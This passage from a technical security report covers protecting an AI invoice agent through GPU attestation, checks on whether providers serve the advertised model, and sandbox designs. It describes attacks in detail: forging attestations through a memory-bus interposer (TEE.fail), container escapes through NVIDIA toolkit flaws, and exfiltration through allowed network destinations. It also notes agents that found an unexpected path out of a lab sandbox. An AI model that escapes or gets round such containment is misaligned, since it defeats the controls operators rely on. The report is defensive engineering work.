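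The measurements may cover only the software that starts the server, not the weights it loads later. To cover the weights too, the company can put the model's approved root hash in the measured software and have that software refuse any model with a different hash. A correct attestation then also shows which model the server will load.

Attestation can fail without an attack. NVIDIA warns that some of its Hopper GPUs permanently switch off faulty memory channels, which changes their measurements. Drivers older than r550.127.05 treat this change as a mismatch. A company that sees this failure should update the driver and test again rather than switch attestation off and lose its protection.

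Outsiders have had trouble examining NVIDIA's design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) says that customers can turn the feature on without changing their AI programs, but that the underlying system is complex, proprietary and has few detailed specifications. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* tested whether data stays protected as it moves between the CPU and the GPU. The messages were encrypted, but information about the queues that carry them was not. That information lets the provider see some of the system's activity, but not the text of an invoice.

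Most of the extra work comes from moving data between the processors. NVIDIA describes two methods, one that copies encrypted data through a shared area called a bounce buffer and one that encrypts the connection directly. Calculations that stay inside the GPU don't need these transfers, so the overhead should be greatest when the engine loads weights or handles many short requests. The invoice company can measure it by processing the same thousand invoices with the feature on and off.

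### TEE.fail

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge attestations. It describes a device that fits between a memory module and the motherboard and records the data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The *TEE.fail* researchers built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple soldering tools.

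The recorded data was encrypted deterministically, so the same data at a given address always produced the same encrypted bytes. When an Intel processor signs an attestation, it looks up values in a table, and which values it looks up depends on secret numbers. Chuang and colleagues modified the operating system to place the table on the memory module they were watching, and forced the processor to use that memory instead of its cache. They recorded the encrypted form of each entry as the processor filled the table, then matched each later lookup against this list. They needed to observe only one signing operation to recover a signing key.

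Researchers extracted keys from a fully updated machine and could use them to sign a report about any software on any computer. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run GPU work without protection while appearing to pass the check. On AMD processors, they extracted signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for the technology. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's position on such attacks unchanged. Intel had said in an article about two similar attacks that its memory encryption was never meant to stop someone with a device on the memory connection. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem and was reportedly preparing a statement,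 according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Chuang and colleagues say Intel can't fix current processors with an update.

The chipmakers' position is consistent, since they designed these products for data centres with restricted physical access. But some customers use attestation because they don't trust the operator. If the invoice company rents from a large cloud provider, the attack requires a dishonest employee with time alone at the server. If it rents a cheap GPU from a stranger on an online marketplace, the stranger owns the machine and can open it at any time, so the attestation proves very little. Some services now also check that a processor is in a known data centre, or accept only processors from an approved list.

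Some attacks need no physical access. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw, CVE-2025-54510, that could let a host administrator interfere with protected virtual machines on some processors. AMD treats this one as a flaw to fix with new firmware, so the client has to check the firmware version in the attestation.

### Checking a provider from its answers

The company sends its harder invoices to a paid provider, which may not offer attestation. The provider could save money by running a smaller model or quantizing the one it advertises, or it could make an honest mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which some providers of the model Kimi K2 scored only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version on statistics about tool calls, which agents depend on most.

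Comparing answers word for word doesn't work, because rounding differences can change an honest server's output. In one test, the same prompt sent 1,000 times to the same engine produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its most likely token.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of answers instead. A tester sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then counts how many positions have the same token in each pair of answers. The distance between the collections is

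distance = average matches within the trusted answers + average matches within the provider's answers − 2 × average matches between the two

If two answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average, and answers from different sources match in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. For identical models, the distance should be close to zero. The tester then estimates the probability that a distance that large would arise by chance, for example by repeatedly shuffling the two collections together, and flags the provider if that probability is below 5%.

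With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of altered models. It did much worse when the only change was storing the weights as 16-bit numbers. In a harder version that compared letters instead of tokens, it detected every substitution of one model for another except some within the Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services for Llama models and flagged 11 whose answers seemed to differ from the original model's. If all 31 had run the model correctly, a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced one or two alarms, so most of the differences were probably real. They don't show dishonesty, because a bug can also change the answers. Providers may also have changed a great deal since then. A company that ran the test every week would get two or three false alarms a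 year from a provider that ran the model correctly, so it should repeat the test before it complains.

Karvonen and colleagues get more information from each answer by controlling the randomness. Many engines choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and the tester start from the same seed, they add the same random numbers and should choose the same token. In the paper's experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched. Where the tokens differ, the tester subtracts the total for the provider's token from the highest total. As with GRIEF, the tester treats a small gap as rounding and a large one as a real difference.

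This method, Token-DiFR, needs no change to the engine. In a variant, Activation-DiFR, the provider also sends a compressed sample of the values the model computes internally. The table compares these methods with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a computation was correct.

| Method | Evidence needed | Measured result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | About 250 short answers from each source | Misses about 23% of altered models at a 5% false-alarm rate | 16-bit weights, closely related models |
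| Token-DiFR | About 300 tokens for 4-bit weights, 1,000 to 5,000 for an 8-bit KV cache | Almost perfect separation at a 1% false-alarm rate | Small changes, when honest servers use varied hardware |
| Activation-DiFR | 2 to 4 tokens for 4-bit weights, up to 20 for an 8-bit KV cache | Almost perfect separation at a 1% false-alarm rate | Doesn't show that the model chose the text |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof for every token | About 18 days of proving for 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model | Far too slow |

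Token-DiFR's results depend on the model. With one Qwen model on mixed hardware, it could not reliably detect a slight change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's token choices are. Combining the scores differently solved this. Token-DiFR also resisted a simple form of cheating, in which a provider adjusts the temperature to hide quantized weights from a cruder test.

A dishonest provider could fool Activation-DiFR by writing any text it liked and then running the correct model over it to produce matching numbers. This wouldn't save money, since the provider still has to run the full model, but that wouldn't deter an attacker who wants to change an account number.

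Token-DiFR is more useful to the invoice company for that reason. If the company logs the seed with each payment request, it can replay the provider's answers on a trusted engine, as it does with its own. If someone changed a digit of the cleaning firm's account number after the model wrote it, the new digit would probably show a large gap. Karvonen and colleagues tested wrong settings and simulated bugs, not deliberate edits like this, so the detection rate is unknown. Periodic sampling would probably miss an attacker who alters one invoice a month, so the company should replay every payment request above a certain amount, before sending the money if the payment can wait.

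The tester also needs the model's weights. If the provider serves a closed model, the company can use Model Equality Testing to compare this month's answers with last month's. This may reveal a change, but not whether the first version was the right one. If an open model has a backdoor, even a perfect replay won't reveal the backdoor, because the trusted engine loads the same weights and writes the same wrong account number.

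## Sandboxed execution: designs, costs and failures

A publisher can validly sign a malicious pickle file, and a genuine engine release can contain a flaw that nobody has found yet. A sandbox can limit the damage in both cases because it restricts all the code inside it, including code nobody suspects. The invoice company has to confine the program that opens an untrusted model, the inference engine, and whatever code the agent runs.

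### What each one needs to reach

The converter, which opens and converts an untrusted model, needs only the model's files. The company runs it a few times a year and can wait for it to start. The engine runs for weeks at a time and needs the GPUs, the reviewed files and a connection to the gateway.

An agent's own code is harder to confine because nobody knows beforehand what it will need. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,833 sessions in which agents ran code step by step. In 30.8% of them, the agent imported new packages after its first step, because agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last. An agent's needs can also shrink, and *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs the network to install packages but not to run the tests that follow. The paper's sandbox, also called Sandlock, lets the program controlling the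 agent withdraw network access between the two steps.

The invoice agent calls tools but doesn't write code. Suppose it has a PDF reader, which extracts the text of each invoice, and the payment tool. The reader needs access to one file and no network, while the payment tool needs a connection to the payment system but doesn't need to open PDFs.

### The boundary an attacker must cross

A program's system calls go to the operating system's kernel, which can reach everything on the machine. The main difference between sandboxes is how much of the kernel they expose to the code inside.

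An ordinary container, such as a Docker container, uses the host's kernel. Linux namespaces limit what the container can see, cgroups limit its memory and processor time, and seccomp blocks some system calls. An attacker who finds a flaw in the kernel, or in the software that sets up containers, may be able to take over the machine and every other container on it. Sandlock applies similar kernel rules to a single program, without a container image or administrator rights, so it has the same weakness. Wang and Zheng recommend using virtual machines to separate hostile customers who share a server.

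gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel in between. Its main part, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that handles most of the container's system calls itself, and a helper called the Gofer passes file requests to the host. An attacker usually has to break the Sentry first, then attack the host through the few calls that the Sentry can make. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) ranks this below a virtual machine because the host still handles some calls. gVisor also lacks some system calls, so it runs fewer programs than Docker does, according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025).

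A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Firecracker emulates only a minimal set of hardware, which *Mewz* (2024) credits for its fast start and small memory use. Kata Containers runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine. An attacker who takes over a microVM's kernel must still get past the hypervisor, which divides the hardware among virtual machines. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) points out that Firecracker's hypervisor, KVM, is part of Linux, so Firecracker's users still trust the host kernel. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which makes a rival product on a different hypervisor. Their point is correct, but code in a virtual machine can directly reach much less of the host kernel than code in a container can.

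With WebAssembly, a developer compiles a program into instructions for an imaginary processor, and a runtime carries them out. The program has its own block of memory and can call only the functions the runtime provides, so it can't open a file unless one of those functions allows it. To escape the sandbox, an attacker has to find a flaw in the runtime, and then gets whatever access the runtime has. Developers must recompile each program for WebAssembly, which is difficult for large libraries such as PyTorch.

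### What the designs cost

Moore and Zenla timed Docker, gVisor, Kata and Firecracker on one server with an eight-core Intel processor. They gave each sandbox four virtual processors and 4 gigabytes of memory, stored the images on the machine beforehand, and averaged five runs. Wang and Zheng timed a one-line command on a six-core workstation and took the median of 20 runs. *Comparing Security and Efficiency of WebAssembly and Linux Containers in Kubernetes* (2024) timed a program that does nothing, with and without Podman, an alternative to Docker. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports gVisor's overhead for healthcare agents.

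| Design | Boundary | Start-up | Running cost | Usual GPU access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Host kernel | About 6 ms (Wang and Zheng) | No measurable loss in a Redis test | Not tested |
| Docker | Host kernel | 0.57 s (Moore and Zenla) | 24% less Redis throughput than without a container (Wang and Zheng) | NVIDIA Container Toolkit |
| gVisor | Sentry, then host kernel | 0.68 s (Moore and Zenla) | CPU speed within 1% of Docker's; file reads 20% to 40% slower (*Caging the Agents*) | NVIDIA Container Toolkit |
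| Kata | Guest kernel, then hypervisor | 1.91 s (Moore and Zenla) | CPU speed within 1% of Docker's | A GPU assigned to the virtual machine |
| Firecracker | Guest kernel, then hypervisor | 2.42 s (Moore and Zenla) | Half of Docker's CPU speed | Normally none |
| WebAssembly in Podman | Runtime, then host kernel | Up to 2.1 s | Not compared here | Only through the runtime |

Firecracker's ranking for startup time depends on what the tester times. Wang and Zheng list it at about 100 milliseconds, faster than Docker, but they describe timing only Docker and their own sandbox, so the Firecracker figure probably comes from elsewhere. Moore and Zenla timed everything up to a running container, and say that lower published figures cover only the virtual machine's boot. They attribute Firecracker's poor CPU result to the container software they ran it with, which apparently made poor use of the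 four processors.

The CPU test also understates gVisor's overhead because it searches for prime numbers, which requires few system calls. When Moore and Zenla compiled the Linux kernel, which requires many, gVisor and Kata took roughly 1.6 to 2.6 times as long as Docker, depending on how one reads the reported percentages. In a web-server test, gVisor took about 15 times as long.

These delays hardly matter to the invoice agent. *Caging the Agents* puts gVisor's delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. Delays can matter much more to a coding agent. If it ran 30 commands a minute and started a new Kata sandbox for each, start-up alone would take 57 seconds of every minute. It could keep one sandbox for the whole session, but then a malicious package from the first command could affect all the later ones.

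Much of the delay can come from fetching software. In a test by Sivaraman and colleagues, a sandbox that needed three Python packages took 17.4 seconds to get ready, and 15.0 of those went on downloading and unpacking the layer that held the packages. With the software already on the machine, importing a single package took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds in the ordinary way. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a program's memory with the package already loaded, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. From 50 snapshots, they estimated that

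restore time ≈ 0.32 seconds + 0.0031 seconds × size in megabytes

so a 200-megabyte snapshot would take just under a second. Their system, Readie, keeps several small snapshots and picks the one that should get each script started soonest.

The company should take snapshots before any invoice or credential enters memory, or every copy will contain it. The company also has to rebuild them after a security fix, because existing snapshots still contain the old code.

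### What cost tests and flaw lists leave out

These timings don't measure how hard a sandbox is to break. Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks on Sandlock, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted folders, and it gave the right result every time. The checks show the rules work, but none of them attacked the kernel that enforces those rules.

Moore and Zenla considered seven container escapes from 2022 to 2024 and concluded that Edera, which gives each container its own kernel, would stop them all. Edera was bound to do well because they chose flaws in Linux and its container software and left out flaws specific to other designs. A fair comparison would include flaws in hypervisors.

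CVE counts don't show which design is more secure either. Far more people use and examine containers than Kata, so researchers would probably report more flaws in containers even if the two were equally strong. A useful test would involve giving skilled attackers the same time and money against each design and recording how often they failed. Without such a test, the company has to judge a sandbox mainly by how much code an attacker would need to defeat.

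### Why GPUs weaken the boundary

To use a GPU, a container needs access to the device and to libraries that match the host's GPU driver. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit supplies both as the container starts. The toolkit runs with privileges on the host, outside the sandbox, but handles images that may come from untrusted sources. Once the container is running, its programs also send commands to that driver, which is large and runs in the host's kernel.

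Wiz found the first serious flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, while studying whether customers of AI services could reach each other's data through a shared GPU. Anyone who controlled a container's image could use the flaw to read the host's files and then take over the host. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2024-104* (2024) scores it 9.0 out of 10 and describes it as a race condition, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2 on 26 September 2024, 25 days after Wiz reported it.

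That fix was incomplete. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23359* describes a way around it, which NVIDIA closed in version 1.17.4. The new version stopped adding certain compatibility libraries to containers by default. Wiz says the attack also worked against containers in gVisor. Its entry is AI-generated but cites Wiz's own research, and the claim fits the design, because the toolkit works on the host and an attack on it doesn't have to go through the Sentry.

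CVE-2025-23266, from July 2025, is a flaw in the hooks that the NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs, which are small programs that help set up a container. Wiz says a malicious container could use it to gain full control of the host. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0, but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* rates it one step below critical because an attacker must already be able to run something in a container on the machine. A service that rents GPUs to strangers gives every customer that ability. EGI, a federation of research computing centres, took the flaw more seriously. Its security group's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025) gave the centres one week to patch the toolkit, protect it in some other way or remove it. Version 1.17.8 contains the fix, according to Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit &lt; 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)*.

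Another race condition followed in July 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives it a score of 8.5 and lists every version up to 1.19.0 as affected. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists version 1.19.1 as the fix.

The Container Device Interface (CDI) is a standard way to list the devices and files a container should receive. Wiz says the 2024 flaw has no effect where CDI is in use, and Red Hat gives CDI as one reason the July 2025 flaw did not affect its own AI system. The invoice company should use CDI and keep the toolkit up to date. It also has to scan the GPU server itself, because the toolkit is on the host and a scan of the container images won't find it.

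A virtual machine can have its own GPU and run the driver itself, which keeps the driver out of the host's kernel. The GPU can still read and write memory directly, however. The IOMMU should confine it to the virtual machine's share of memory, but the GPUBreach attack described earlier took over a computer with the IOMMU on. Confidential computing doesn't solve this problem because it mainly protects a tenant from the host.

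The simplest precaution is to run only the engine on the GPU server, from an image the company has pinned. The gateway, the orchestrator and the model converter can run on other machines that don't need the toolkit.

### Limits on the network and on credentials

Code can send data out of a sandbox without escaping it, through any connection the sandbox allows. The limit on outbound connections failed in some of the 2026 cases mentioned in the first section. According to NVIDIA, agents in those cases found an unexpected path from a lab environment to the open internet.

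An outbound allowlist blocks connections to every destination except those the operator has named. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI agent to only git* (2026) shows a policy that also specifies which programs may connect. It lets git, a tool for managing source code, connect to GitHub, but another program in the same sandbox can't use that permission.

An allowed destination can still receive stolen data. If an agent may write to GitHub, malicious code could copy the company's invoices to the attacker's repository. Sandlock can restrict requests by type and web address as well as by host, but for encrypted traffic it must first decrypt the requests, which requires the sandboxed program to trust a certificate that the operator installs. Without that certificate, Sandlock can check only which host the encrypted traffic is going to.

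The company can run its own package mirror so that the sandbox needs no connection to PyPI. The mirror is also a good place to enforce a minimum release age. It should refuse uploads and serve only packages the company has already approved. If it forwarded requests for unknown packages to PyPI, malicious code could hide stolen data in the package names it requested.

Credentials can also stay outside the sandbox. A proxy adds the real key to each approved request after it leaves the program, so malicious code inside never sees the key and can't use it elsewhere. The code can still make any request the proxy approves. NVIDIA considers using a proxy stronger than giving the agent a narrow credential, and a company can do both. If the proxy holds only a short-lived token for a single payment, someone who breaks into the proxy gets less access.

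For the invoice agent, the proxy should add the payment credential only to valid payment requests sent to the payment system. Adding it to every request would be little better than giving the agent the credential.

### Agent runtimes

OpenShell is NVIDIA's open-source program for running agents in sandboxes. According to NVIDIA's documentation, a control server creates each sandbox and sends it a policy. Inside the sandbox, a supervisor program starts first, removes privileges, and then launches the agent. The supervisor uses Landlock, a Linux feature that Sandlock also uses, to limit which files the agent can access, and it sends ordinary network traffic through a proxy that checks it against the policy. The agent sends model requests to a special local address, and OpenShell forwards them without showing the agent the provider's key.

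OpenShell's isolation boundary depends on whether the operator chooses Docker, Podman, Kubernetes or a microVM. With Docker, the supervisor, the agent and the host all share a kernel, so one kernel flaw could defeat the policy and expose the host. With a microVM, an attacker who exploits the same flaw should remain inside the virtual machine, but might still get the credentials that the supervisor receives there. For sandboxes that need a GPU on Linux, the microVM option uses QEMU, a virtual machine program that emulates much more hardware than Firecracker.

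Operators can change the network policy while the agent runs, but they have to recreate the sandbox to change file and process limits. If the supervisor can't fetch an update, it keeps the last working policy. This prevents an interruption from removing the limits, but a sandbox cut off from its control server could keep access that the company has just withdrawn. In an emergency, the company should revoke the credential at the payment system as well.

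NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime blocks unauthorized agent network connections during development by default?* (2026) says that OpenShell blocks every connection the policy doesn't list. The policy in its standard community image lists connections for Claude Code, package installs and git, none of which the invoice agent needs. Following the quick-start instructions also runs an installation script from the project's main branch and fetches the supervisor under the "latest" tag. Given the LiteLLM attacks, the company should pin both to fixed versions.

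Kubernetes (2026) describes Agent Sandbox, a different kind of project, for companies that run many agents. Kubernetes normally manages interchangeable copies of a program, but an agent is a single program that has to keep its own state. Agent Sandbox gives each agent a stable identity and manages its lifecycle. According to *Agent Sandbox*, the project leaves isolation to software such as gVisor or Kata. An operator who selects neither may therefore get an ordinary container under the name "sandbox".

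Agent Sandbox can also keep a pool of sandboxes that have already started. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) says this cuts the wait to less than a second, but gives no test conditions. The pool reduces the start-up delay of a slower, stronger design, but it leaves machines idle. Google also describes a setting that deletes a sandbox at a fixed time, which limits how long an intruder can stay in it.

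### What malicious code could reach in the invoice agent

If a forged invoice exploits a flaw in the PDF reader and runs code there, what that code can reach depends on where the company runs the reader.

| Where the reader runs | Reachable at once | Reachable after breaking the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator's own account | Credentials for the mailbox, gateway and payment system | No boundary to break |
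| Docker | Files and keys the company passed in, and usually the network | The whole machine, through a flaw in the host kernel |
| gVisor | The same as Docker | The whole machine, usually after flaws in both the Sentry and the host |
| Kata or Firecracker | The same as Docker | The whole machine, through a flaw in the hypervisor |
| WebAssembly | Only what the runtime provides | Whatever the runtime's own process can reach |

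Moving the invoice reader from Docker to Kata changes only the last column of the table. If the company passes the payment credential into a microVM and leaves the network open, an attacker can steal the credential without escaping the microVM. If the reader gets only one invoice, with no network or keys, the attacker can reach only that invoice, even in a Docker container, unless they find another flaw.

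The company can run the reader and the payment tool in separate sandboxes and let only text pass from the reader to the payment tool. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock to connect sandboxes in this way, but they warn that it doesn't control the text's content. Malicious code in the reader could still send a false amount or account number, which the payment system's checks would have to catch.

A two-second start-up time is acceptable for the invoice agent, so the company could reasonably use Kata for the reader and the model converter, and a separate GPU server for the engine. For agents that change production systems, NVIDIA's guidance also calls for task-specific access, independent checks, and human approval for high-impact actions. After every update, someone should test each sandbox with a harmless program that tries to open an outside website, read a planted file and contact the payment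 system. All three attempts should fail in the reader's sandbox.
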